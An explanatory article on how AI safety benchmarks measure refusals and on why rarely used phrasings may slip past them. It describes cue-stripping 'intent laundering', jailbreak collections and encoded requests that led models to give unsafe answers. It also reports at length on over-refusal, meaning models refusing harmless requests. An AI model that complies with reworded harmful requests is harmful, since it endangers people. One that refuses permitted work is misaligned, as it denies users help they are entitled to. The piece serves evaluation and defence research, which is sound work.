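# Rare phrasings and AI safety benchmarks

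## What is a rare phrasing, and how do safety benchmarks measure safety?

A safety benchmark is a set of test requests that evaluators send to an AI language model to measure how often it gives harmful help. A language model is a program that generates text, and developers train the chatbots built on these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. A rare phrasing is a wording that few people would choose for a request but that asks for the same thing as the usual wording. Benchmarks usually contain each harmful request in one plain wording, while the public may word it in hundreds of ways. If a model refuses the plain wording but answers some of the others, its benchmark score overstates its safety.

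### From a request to a score

An *intent* is what the person asking wants to obtain, whatever words they use. Evaluators enter each intent in the benchmark as one item, the *seed*, with a single wording, its *canonical phrasing*. They send that wording to the model, and a *judge*, either a person or another model, labels the response safe or unsafe. The *unsafe compliance rate*, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that get a usefully harmful answer.

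Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, put the last steps into a formula. Take a harmful behaviour y and N test prompts x₁ to x_N meant to elicit it from a model f. A classifier c gives 1 if the model's completion f(xₙ) exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not, so that

attack success rate = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xₙ), y).

HarmBench contains 510 such behaviours, 400 of which are text-only. It is mainly meant for comparing attack methods, so an attack method first turns each behaviour into test prompts. A benchmark without attacks sends the behaviour as written, so N is 1.

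AILuminate, an industry benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, uses this procedure at full scale. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of 12,000 prompts, one for practice and one kept secret, each with 1,000 prompts for each of 12 kinds of hazard. Several language models together judge the responses, and the score is the fraction judged unsafe. An "Excellent" grade requires at most 0.1% unsafe responses, or twelve out of 12,000. The lower grades depend on how the system compares with a reference system.

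A benchmark's results depend on the judge that labels the responses. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, first tried a detector that looks for fixed strings of words, but it missed most of the unsafe answers. They used a language model, Claude, instead, and had a person label 185 of the same responses without seeing Claude's labels. The two sets of labels for unsafe compliance had a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect. Claude judged separately whether the model refused and whether it provided useful harmful content. A vague or useless answer can be neither a refusal nor unsafe, so the unsafe compliance rate can't be calculated by subtracting the refusal rate from 100%.

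Models can also fail by refusing harmless requests, which is called *over-refusal*. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a benchmark made only of harmful requests.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 79% use the share of passes and failures as their main or only measure, 89% use a fixed dataset, and 68% consist of isolated single exchanges.

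### The long tail of wordings

Suppose someone wants to know how to get red wine out of a white shirt. Here are five ways to ask, from common to very rare. The ranks are invented, and the shares follow from a rule explained below the table.

| Label | Wording | Assumed rank | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | How do I get red wine out of a white shirt? | 1 | 13.4% |
| x₂ | What's the best way to remove a red wine stain from a white shirt? | 5 | 2.7% |
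| x₃ | knocked merlot all down my white shirt, can it be saved and how | 60 | 0.22% |
| x₄ | Hou dae A get reid wine oot ma white sark? | 400 | 0.033% |
| x₅ | By what means might one banish claret from a shirt of snowy hue? | 1,000 | 0.013% |

A benchmark would most likely contain x₁ as the canonical phrasing. The other four are *rewrites*, other wordings of the seed that are meant to keep its intent. *Intent preservation* refers to whether they do. "How do I get wine out of a shirt?" doesn't preserve the intent of x₁ because it drops the colour of the shirt. Bleach is an option only on white cloth, so the person would get a different answer. A rewrite of a harmful request also has to keep the degree of harm.

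The last column is based on Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf. The law states that a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one divided by its rank, so the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often. The many rare words that follow the few frequent ones are called the *long tail*. Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) note in *LongTail-Swap*, a study of how language models handle rare words, that the term is loose and usually covers words that occur fewer than ten times per million.

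Suppose the shirt question has exactly 1,000 wordings, and their frequencies follow the same rule. The most common wording accounts for 13.4% of all requests, the top ten for 39%, and the top hundred for 69%. The other 900 make up the remaining 31%, though none has a share above 0.14%. An evaluator who looked for important wordings one at a time would skip all 900 and miss almost a third of what people ask.

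Zipf's law is about words, and extending it to whole requests is an assumption. There is some evidence that one intent has many wordings, though it comes from web search. In *UQV100*, Bailey, Moffat and colleagues wrote short background stories for 100 information needs and asked 263 crowd workers which queries they would use. They collected 10,835 queries, of which 5,764 were distinct after normalising the text and correcting the spelling. That is about 58 wordings per need, from about 108 submissions. Chatbot requests tend to be longer than search queries and leave more room for variation, so they probably have more than 58 wordings per need, but the figures do not show the shape of the tail.

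Like safety benchmarks, the test collections used in search research conventionally express each need in only one wording. *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) explains that using more than one query was expensive and people thought it unnecessary. Later experiments found that search results were inconsistent from one wording to another.

### Three senses of "rare"

So far "rare" has meant rare among users. In this field it can also mean rare in the model's training text, or assigned a low probability by a language model. The three senses often coincide, as they presumably do for x₅, but a phrasing can be rare in one sense and not in another.

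Dialect shows most clearly that a wording's rarity among users depends on which users one counts. The wording x₄, which is Scots, is rare among everyone who writes to a chatbot in some form of English but ordinary among people who write Scots. A wording can also be everyday speech for a large community and barely appear in training data. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, ran a classifier over 12 collections of training text and labelled between 0.0009% and 0.18% of documents as African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. These shares may be too high. When native speakers checked a sample from one collection, they found features of the variety in fewer than half of the flagged texts, many of which were lists of search terms and artists' names. The check did not measure how many texts in the variety the classifier missed.

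Conversely, headlines like "7 Easy Ways to Remove Red Wine Stains" are common on web pages, but hardly anyone would type one as a request.

A model calculates the probability of a text by assigning a probability to each successive piece and multiplying these together. Each further piece multiplies the result by a number below one, so long texts are less probable than short ones even if nothing about them is odd. For this reason, *In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023), a study of statements to which models assign low probability, compares only statements of similar length and format. A low probability also differs from a low count in the training data. "How do I get beetroot out of a white pillowcase?" may never have appeared anywhere, but each word is easy to predict from the ones before. Models can also perform differently on words they have seen equally often. Algayres and colleagues compared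 models trained on 10 million and on 100 million words, and the models trained on more words did better on rare words that had occurred equally often in both datasets.

Rarity among users is the sense that matters for estimating how much harm gets through, because it determines how often a model receives a wording. The other two senses help explain why a model might mishandle it. Confusing these senses is a practical problem because researchers can calculate a model's probabilities in an afternoon, but records of real usage are in companies' private logs. Researchers may therefore be tempted to substitute those probabilities for usage data.

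### Notation

For an intent i, let P(x|i) be the probability that a person with this intent uses the wording x. These probabilities add up to 1 over all wordings and form the *usage distribution*. In the table, P(x₁|i) is 0.134. Let q(x) be the probability that the model fails when it receives x. Failure means an unsafe answer if the intent is harmful, and a refusal if it is harmless, as with the shirt.

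A benchmark with one canonical phrasing per seed measures q only at that phrasing and averages over seeds. Zhou and colleagues explicitly state the assumption behind this practice, which is that one phrasing can represent the intent in general. The assumption would hold if nearly everybody used the canonical phrasing, if q were about the same for every wording, or if the differences canceled out. The first condition is doubtful, since 87% of requests in our example use a wording other than x₁. Experiments are needed to determine whether q stays about the same across wordings.

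Ghosh and colleagues list this problem among the reasons a score may be off. Any set of prompts is a sample from what they call an "infinite linguistic space", and a given sample may suit one system better than another. They considered errors by the judge the largest source of uncertainty in AILuminate, but allowed that the others might also be substantial. Their third source is randomness in the model's responses, which has to be separated from the effect of wording. Zhou and colleagues do this with a *noise floor*, which they measure by sending the same prompt several times and counting how often the safety label changes. Only variation above that floor can be due to wording.

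An evaluator who knows q for several wordings can average it, weighting each wording by how often people use it, or look at the worst case. One worst-case measure is the *union rate*, the share of seeds that get an unsafe answer under at least one of the wordings tested.

Weighting by usage already exists at a coarser level. Yu and colleagues multiply a model's rate of non-refusal on each type of harm by how common that type is in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. Those rates are close, but hateful requests were nearly three times as common, and the estimated exposure for that type was about six times as high. The method counts every non-refusal as a failure, which penalizes vague and useless answers too heavily. Weighting by P(x|i) applies the same reasoning within a single intent, to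 wordings instead of types of harm.

### Earlier tests on the tail

Researchers tested language models on altered and unusual inputs before they applied the idea to refusals. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) borrowed the software engineering practice of testing a program only by its inputs and outputs. Their method, CheckList, has three kinds of test. The first uses simple cases with a known right answer. The second, the invariance test, changes the input in a way that should not change the output. The third changes the input in a way that should shift the output in a known direction. For example, a tester adds an insult to a customer's message and checks that the system does not rate the message as more positive.

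Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment analysis systems from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with two research models. Replacing neutral words with other neutral words changed the verdict in 9% to 16% of cases, depending on the system. Swapping one place name for another changed the verdict of Google's system in 21% of cases. They also tested two research models on recognising duplicate questions. Both scored about 91% on the standard test set, but when one question in a pair was a paraphrase of the other, the first model failed to recognise the duplicate in 69% of cases and the second in 25%. These results showed the same gap between benchmark scores and behaviour under rewording six years earlier, on a task unrelated to safety. However, most of the changed wordings, such as "Do you think I can gain weight from not eating enough?", were not rare.

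*In Search of the Long-Tail* set out to generate improbable statements. Its method starts from logical rules, fills in one variable at a time, has a second model check the facts, and keeps the values to which a language model assigns the lowest probability. For example, a common statement says that an organisation with a branch in the Great Lakes Region has an office in North America; the rare counterpart replaces these places with the Tarapacá Region and South America. The resulting dataset contains 108,000 statements, half common and half rare. When asked whether the conclusion followed, GPT-4 was right on 23.6% of the common statements and 18.7% of the rare ones, a relative drop of 21%. People, who could use a search engine, scored 83% and 82%. GPT-4's scores are so low partly because an answer counted only if the model got it right under all 13 wordings of the question, and its results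 varied considerably with the wording.

The rare statements contain rarer facts, so the drop reflects both unfamiliar content and unfamiliar phrasing. The models are also several generations old. A side result may hold up longer. When the researchers told GPT-4 to use less frequent terms, its statements were no less probable than before. Anyone who plans to get rare phrasings by asking a model for them should measure how probable the results are.

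Algayres and colleagues tested single words. LongTail-Swap takes two correct sentences, such as "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea", and swaps their key words, so that the boat sleeps and the cat sails. A model passes if it gives the correct versions a higher probability. The test sorts words by how often they occur in the training text, from once to more than 512 times. Across 16 small models, accuracy on word meaning was about 30 percentage points lower for the rarest words than for the most frequent, though it stayed above chance even for words seen once. The models' scores also varied up to 3.8 times as much on rare words as on frequent ones, so a test of common words alone would have understated the differences between models. The models had only about 150 million parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than a commercial chatbot has, and Algayres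 and colleagues do not claim to know how the effect changes with model size.

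## What phrasings do current safety tests contain?

Most public safety tests consist of short English commands that state the harmful purpose outright. The best-studied examples are AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests from 2023, and HarmBench, from 2024. Other researchers have built newer benchmarks from them. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) counted over 5,700 papers that cite AdvBench, HarmBench or one of the main benchmarks derived from them.

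### Words that announce bad intent

Golchin and Wetter, who work at the data company Labelbox, combined AdvBench with the 200 standard items of HarmBench and looked for the most frequent words, word pairs and three-word sequences. They first removed function words such as "the" and instruction verbs such as "write" and "create". Among the 40 most frequent entries of each length, they found an unusual number of expressions that signal a bad purpose, which they call *triggering cues*. Some cues, such as "steal", sound bad in any context, while others depend on the words around them, as "commit" does in "commit identity theft". A cue can also consist entirely of innocent words, as in "without getting caught", which suggests that the person asking expects trouble.

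In this style, the question about the stained shirt would become something like "Write a detailed tutorial on removing red wine from a borrowed white shirt without the owner finding out," which few people with a stained shirt would write.

The grammar is just as uniform. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) points out that every item in AdvBench is a command. HarmBench's direct requests are short, averaging about 18 tokens (words or pieces of words) according to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026).

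Collections of *jailbreaks*, prompts built to get past a model's refusals, are much more varied. The adversarial prompts in one of them, WildJailbreak, average about 142 tokens, because language models rewrote each direct request using two to seven tricks collected from real use. But these prompts are worded the way someone determined to beat the safeguards would write. Most of what an ordinary person might type is less blunt than a direct command and less elaborate than a jailbreak, and neither kind of collection covers it well.

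Golchin and Wetter conclude that AdvBench and HarmBench misrepresent real attacks, which they define as requests that hide their purpose, are carefully crafted and differ from everyday prompts. A blunt request can't meet that definition, so part of the conclusion follows from the definition itself. They also assert that even minimally skilled wrongdoers rarely write so openly, but they present no records of what wrongdoers write. The claim is plausible for a fraudster who has been refused before, but someone in despair or furious at a former partner may well type exactly what they want.

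However, when Golchin and Wetter removed the cues, models that had refused most of the original requests gave unsafe answers to most of the altered ones.

### Counting near-duplicates

Golchin and Wetter also measured how often the items in each dataset repeat one another. They passed each item through a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Then they compared every item with every other item in the same dataset. For two lists a and b, the cosine similarity is

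similarity(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²).

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and is near 0 when they are unrelated. An item counts as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other item reaches a chosen threshold, and as unique otherwise.

The share of questions counted as unique depends heavily on the similarity threshold. Suppose a set has four household questions, about wine on a white shirt (A), wine on a white blouse (B), coffee on a white shirt (C) and limescale in a kettle (D). The similarity is 0.96 for A and B, 0.88 for A and C, 0.86 for B and C, and below 0.4 for every pair that includes D. At a threshold of 0.95, A and B are duplicates and half the set is unique. At 0.85, only D is unique, although wine and coffee stains may well need different treatment.

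In AdvBench, over 45% of the items had a near-duplicate at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and over 11% had one at 0.99, where the two items are practically identical. The table shows the share of unique items at 0.85. Because items in a larger dataset are more likely to have a match, Golchin and Wetter compared each dataset with an equal number of problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems.

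| Dataset | Items | Unique at 0.85 | Unique among as many maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | about 11% | nearly 94% |
| HarmBench (standard items) | 200 | 84% | 96.5% |

HarmBench is far less repetitive than AdvBench, so the criticism applies mainly to the older set. The 11% figure should also be read with care, because an encoder will rate one-line commands about crime as similar even if each has a different aim, whereas maths problems are short stories with different people and objects. Golchin and Wetter knew that shared openings raise similarity and chose an encoder they expected to be less affected. Still, the result at 0.95 is better evidence of true repetition than the result at 0.85.

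Repeated prompts make a score look more precise than it is. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, point out that the usual datasets are small, typically 100 to 500 harmful prompts. If 75 of 150 prompts succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, and that interval applies only to new prompts of the same kind. If the 520 items in AdvBench were independent, the margin of error around a measured rate of 50% would be about 4.3 percentage points. But when Golchin and Wetter merged all AdvBench items with a similarity above 0.9 for their own experiments, only 207 were left. If merged items always get the same verdict, the margin for the full list is at least 6.8 points.

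Many researchers use only part of a dataset. Beyer and colleagues found evaluations with as few as 40 or 50 prompts, often with little explanation of how the researchers had picked them. A sample that small from AdvBench could easily contain the same request several times.

AdvBench has several items for some intents, but their wording barely differs, so they test each of those intents in roughly one way and can't substitute for rewrites.

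### How seeds spread from one benchmark to the next

Reusing old items saves work, lets researchers compare results with earlier papers, and avoids publishing new harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues give the last of these as a reason for basing their study of rewording on public benchmarks.

Benchmarks vary in how much they copy word for word from older ones. StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, takes 25 of them directly from AdvBench. SORRY-Bench draws on ten earlier datasets, but only 26 of its 440 items are identical to older ones. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for chatbots that adapt to their user, in turn collects its harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and other existing sets.

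*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) tests systems that look up documents before they answer. It adapts AILuminate's list of hazards and uses candidate questions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote to be answerable from Wikipedia articles. The resulting 987 questions are new, but a single model drafted them, so its habits of phrasing probably run through the whole set. Simply telling the model to vary its wording might not fix this, since GPT-4, as described earlier, failed to produce less probable statements on request.

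These shared origins matter when someone treats several benchmarks as separate evidence. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports safety on three "complementary" benchmarks, including HarmBench and JailbreakBench. Golchin and Wetter list JailbreakBench among the derivatives of AdvBench and HarmBench. The three benchmarks may well complement each other in topic, but a model that has learned to refuse one style of request could do well on both HarmBench and JailbreakBench.

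A similar problem affects tests of whether a safety method generalises. *Chain of Risk* (2026) developed its method on prompts pooled from seven sources, including HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench. It then tested the method on four other sources, including AdvBench. It called the prompts from all four "out-of-distribution", meaning of a different kind from the development data, although StrongREJECT contains AdvBench items.

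The researchers removed near-duplicates using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "How do I get red wine out of a white shirt?" and "What's the best way to remove a red wine stain from a white shirt?" share 5 words out of 19, which gives 0.26. This filter catches copies but misses prompts that express the same intent in different words, and it does not reduce similarity in style. The researchers also dropped prompts that were not in English or were unusually long or short. Such cleaning is routine, and it removes some of the rarest phrasings before anyone tests them.

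Copied items probably explain little of the agreement between benchmarks. Golchin and Wetter ran ten models on the unaltered AdvBench requests and found an average unsafe compliance rate of 3.9%. On StrongREJECT, with the 25 shared items removed and one model replaced by a close relative, the average was 3.5%. This agreement is decent evidence that q, the probability of failure, is low for blunt requests on many subjects, but it provides no information about q for other wordings.

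### Test wording and real requests

No published study seems to have directly compared the wording of safety benchmarks with that of real harmful requests. This is a serious gap, because the complaint that benchmarks sound artificial depends on this comparison.

The most relevant evidence comes from work on filters for toxic language. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected real user queries to an open-source chatbot and labelled the toxic ones. Models trained on earlier toxicity datasets, mostly built from social media posts, did poorly on these queries. People evidently write differently to chatbots than to each other. But benchmarks such as AdvBench already contain requests to a chatbot, so this result doesn't show whether those requests are phrased like real ones.

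Some researchers test models on real requests as well as benchmark items. *RealSafe-R1* (2025), for example, uses 254 harmful prompts from the chat collection WildChat alongside StrongREJECT. The two sets contain different intents, so a difference in scores could come from subject or severity as well as wording. To isolate wording, a researcher would have to compare a benchmark item with several real requests that have the same intent.

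WildChat has a million conversations, so researchers need software to find the harmful requests. If the software relies on alarming words, it will find the blunt requests and miss the subtle ones, making real users' harmful requests seem more like AdvBench's than they are. This is a concern because toxicity filters performed poorly on ToxicChat.

Two OpenAI studies examine how realistic tests are by measuring how well their results predict failures after release. The first, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), had five recent OpenAI models write a new final response to each of about 100,000 WildChat conversations. It compared the rates of 19 kinds of failure in these responses with the rates in OpenAI's private traffic. For three of the models, the predicted rates were on average within roughly a factor of three of the actual ones, although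 the conversations were two to three years old. Predictions were far worse for failures connected with tools and long tasks.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants realistic phrasings without access to private logs, although Sheahan and Carroll compared failure rates, not wordings. WildChat's users also knew their conversations would become public, which may have discouraged those with the most sensitive requests. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and in 3% of the samples the user only said hello.

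The second study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, shows that real wording alone doesn't make a test representative. It compares two ways of using requests from people using the released product. One takes a random sample of conversations and has the new model write the next response. The other, an existing OpenAI test called Challenging Prompts, uses requests that made earlier models misbehave. Where the rate of some kind of disallowed content later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the random sample correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 of 13, about the same as guessing.

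Both tests contained text that real people had typed, but the researchers had selected it differently. A benchmark of rare phrasings could fail in the same way if it kept only the wordings that had once fooled a model. The comparison included only thirteen cases, and OpenAI was assessing its own method. For GPT-5.4, the random sample gave a better estimate in only 11 of 20 categories than simply assuming that each rate would stay the same.

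### Current practice

AILuminate addresses the weaknesses of small datasets mainly by being larger, which Beyer and colleagues welcome as a step forward. Its 12,000 secret prompts are also harder to memorise than a public list. A larger dataset reduces the error that comes from having few items, but it covers the long tail of phrasings only if the extra prompts express the same intents in different words. If all 12,000 prompts had separate intents, the benchmark would still test each intent in only one wording.

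Companies' internal tests may be more varied. OpenAI says that many of its traditional evaluations come from production traffic. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI reported that the model responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from production and from human red-teamers, people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Real traffic includes misspellings, dialects and odd turns of phrase that benchmark authors are unlikely to think of. But outsiders cannot read these prompts, so they cannot check how many rare phrasings the tests cover.

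OpenAI has also accepted the general principle that a test should match the distribution of real use, in a post about models that work on long tasks. The post followed incidents that led the company to pause internal use of one such model and build new tests from the observed failures. A revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. This remark is about OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for unwanted goals and behaviour in the model itself, but it applies equally well to tests of wording.

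Golchin and Wetter suspect that developers' internal tests share the faults of the public ones. They designed their changes using only public datasets, and the changes worked on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other companies, all of which had judged their models reasonably safe. This is weak evidence at best, because a company might test many wordings, fix the problems it finds and still miss these particular changes.

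Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 published safety benchmarks and classified 170 of them, or 81%, as testing only known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new forms of known risks, for example by automatically transforming a starting prompt repeatedly. Only seven go further. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the numbers as indicative.

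They also found that 94% of the benchmarks acknowledge some uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer. Few researchers address the uncertainty that takes more work to measure, such as how scores vary across repeated runs or different wordings, even though scores often change with both. Only 34% of the benchmarks state which risks they leave out. Yu and colleagues recommend that authors list these omissions and draw prompts from real conversations. Researchers who use only one wording per seed could at least disclose that limitation.

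### The case for plain wording

One advantage of plain wording is that everyone can use the same text. Beyer and colleagues note that companies with large private datasets still report results on public ones, because otherwise nobody could compare their work with academic research. If each laboratory reworded the tests itself, a difference between two models' scores might only reflect the different wording.

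Limited computing power is another reason tests use few wordings. One common attack method needs 256,000 passes through the model for a single request with its default settings, so testing ten wordings per request would take more computation than most universities have. Small sets can also be enough when an effect is large. Beyer and colleagues, who argue for bigger datasets, cite a study that needed only 50 requests to show convincingly that a new attack worked. Computation is a much weaker reason to limit wordings in tests without attacks, where each extra wording needs just one more response and one more verdict.

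Plain requests are also easier to judge. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health in which some simulated users state their problem directly and others only hint at it. The automated judge gave exactly the same rating as an expert for 77% of 30 sampled responses. They disagreed mainly where the expert had inferred something unstated in the conversation. Blunt requests require little inference of this kind. When a model answers an indirect request, people can reasonably disagree about whether the model failed or whether the request was still harmful.

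Plainly worded requests are a fair minimum test, and some models still fail it. On the unaltered HarmBench requests, which are openly harmful, Golchin and Wetter measured unsafe compliance rates from 0.5% for GPT-4o to 36% for Grok 4. A developer can detect a rate as high as Grok 4's without testing requests in Scots or Shakespearean English.

A low score is harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in actual use and adding a safety margin, as engineers do when they build a bridge to carry more than its expected load. This makes sense if models fail more often on other wordings than on the canonical one. But if they fail less often on the wordings people mostly use, the benchmark's rate is not a lower bound. The size of the margin also depends on how failure rates differ between these wordings, which is unknown.

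## Why might a model refuse a common phrasing and comply with a rare one?

There are four main explanations, and more than one may apply to the same rewrite. The model may have learned to react to particular words that the rare phrasing lacks. Its safety training may not have covered that kind of text. The model, or a filter that screens its messages, may not understand the phrasing. The rewrite may also add a second task that competes with refusing, in which case rarity isn't the cause. Each explanation has consequences that researchers can look for.

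| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Telltale words | The model also refuses harmless requests that contain the words |
| Coverage gap | Training on rewrites helps, but mostly with similar rewrites |
| Poor understanding | Answers become less useful as refusals become rarer |
| Competing task | Rare wording has little effect unless the rewrite also adds a task |

### Telltale words

"How do I kill the mould on a white shirt?" is a harmless question, but a model may have learned to associate "kill" with requests it should refuse. If so, replacing "kill" with "remove" should make a refusal less likely, even though the meaning stays the same.

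In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) ran this kind of test on eight open models. They took harmless requests that the models had refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that had no harmful associations. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that had little influence on refusal changed the rate by at most 2 points.

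They also appended single words to harmless requests that one model almost never refused. They chose the ten words with the strongest effect, from a ranking topped by slurs and terms for sex and violent crime. These words raised refusals by 37 points compared with neutral words of similar length. This result is less clear than the one with synonyms, because in nearly all the refusals the model treated the extra word as part of the request. It may have taken the word as a sign that the person wanted something else.

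Zhang and colleagues also deleted phrases such as "without getting caught", one of Golchin and Wetter's cues, from 57 harmless requests. Refusals fell by 4 to 50 points, although the deletion changes what the person is asking.

The prediction about over-refusal therefore holds, at least for these models. The same words also affect whether models refuse harmful requests. Replacing the most influential word with a harmless-sounding synonym, where one existed, lowered refusals by 8 to 23 points. But the responses' harmfulness score, assigned by another model, rose by at most 0.04, so many of the requests that were no longer refused evidently still didn't get harmful help.

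*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) shows how models might acquire these reactions during training. Researchers trained models on 256 harmful requests and varied the form of the responses. In one version, a stock refusal sentence appeared only in responses to the about 51 requests that contained a chosen keyword. The researchers then tested the models on harmless requests containing that keyword. Both the uniformity of the stock sentence and its link to the keyword affected how often the models wrongly refused. Models trained only on explanations of why a request was harmful wrongly refused less often.

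Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, found that ordinary words can also become cues for refusal. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from harmful training requests and keep everything else, including phrases like "Can you help me". A version of Llama 3 altered to refuse very little refused 4% of these stripped requests. After they trained it only on refusals of the harmful originals, it refused all of the stripped requests. When the training also included harmless examples, it still refused 71%.

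The retrained model refused 96% of school maths problems when the harmless examples were about 22,000 general-purpose ones, but only 1% when they were 248 examples based on the stripped requests. However, the share of harmful SORRY-Bench requests it did not refuse rose from 1.4% to 8%. Commercial chatbots don't refuse most maths problems, so the experiment is better evidence of how the problem arises than of its size.

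### Gaps in safety training

The idea of a coverage gap comes from *Jailbroken* (2023), which called it *mismatched generalization*. Safety training uses a smaller and less varied collection of text than pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a huge range of text. The model can therefore learn to follow kinds of instructions that it never learns to refuse. For example, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could follow instructions in a standard computer encoding, probably because they had seen it in pretraining, but they did not reliably refuse harmful requests written that way. Developers have long since replaced both models, so this result supports the mechanism but doesn't show how current models respond to encoded text.

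Xue and colleagues reworded their stripped requests in three steps, each less similar to the training data than the last. The model trained on both refusals and harmless examples refused 71% of the requests after the first step, 64% after the second and 45% after the third. But the third step also removed details, so some of the decline in refusals may come from the change in content. For example, a request about documents in a filing cabinet became one about documents in an office.

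If coverage gaps are the cause, training on rewritten prompts should help. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond to altered prompts as it already did to the plain versions. One method matched the model's responses and the other matched its internal activations. Both made the model less sensitive to irrelevant changes in the prompt.

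How well such training generalizes is less clear. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) used 100 HarmBench requests for training, each with a jailbreak version, and tested on 100 different HarmBench requests in the same format. This design tests whether a model can handle new intents, but not whether it can handle new kinds of wording.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tested models on ClearHarm, a set of 179 harmful requests that were further from the training data. Training a model to give consistent responses raised its refusal rate from 49% to 87%. Ordinary training in following instructions raised it to 65%, so about 40% of the gain didn't depend on consistency. Three methods that matched internal calculations lowered it to between 34% and 39%. The large gain from training for consistent responses suggests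 that the benefit can extend well beyond the training examples, contrary to the prediction. But ClearHarm contains only harmful requests, so the result needs a matching test for over-refusal.

Some evidence also suggests that safe behaviour is inherently harder to generalise than unsafe behaviour. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) trained models to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher, first in flying a simulated quadcopter and then in using office software. The models imitated both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but they carried the safe behaviour over to new tasks considerably less well. The experiments varied the tasks rather than the wording, so they support the coverage explanation only by analogy.

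### Training guard models on paraphrases

Many chatbots rely on a *guard model*, a separate model that labels messages safe or unsafe. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested whether training could make these labels depend less on wording. They paraphrased the chatbot's responses but not the users' requests, so their results apply to how guard models label responses, not to whether a chatbot refuses a request.

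One guard model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 out of 1, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. Scores below 0.5 count as unsafe, so the guard would have flagged the second refusal.

Pinneri and Louizos had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, write responses to prompts from a dataset about toxic language, paraphrase each response and discard paraphrases that changed the meaning. For each set of paraphrases they calculated a target score p̂ and trained the guard to reduce the average distance of the individual scores from it:

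loss = (1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − p̂|.

No person had to label the responses. The target depends on how the scores are spread. If a few paraphrases score much lower than the rest, the target is the 75th percentile, near the higher group. If a few score much higher, the target is the 25th percentile, so that a few favourable wordings can't make an unsafe response look safe. If the spread is roughly even, the target is slightly below the middle.

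Suppose five ways of declining to answer get scores of 0.41, 0.80, 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98. Two are well below the others, so the target is 0.97 and the loss is 0.15. Training pulls the two low scores up. If the target were the mean, 0.82, training would also pull the three correct and confident scores down.

To measure the effect, Pinneri and Louizos counted a *label flip* whenever at least one paraphrase of a response got a different label from the original. Like the union rate, this measure tends to rise with the number of wordings tested. They calculated the flip rate separately for responses that the guard had rated confidently unsafe (0.25 or less), ambiguous, and confidently safe (0.75 or more). The table shows the average of the three rates and the accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of human-labelled responses.

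| Guard model | Flips before | Flips after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% | 18.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4% | 15.2% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% | 6.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

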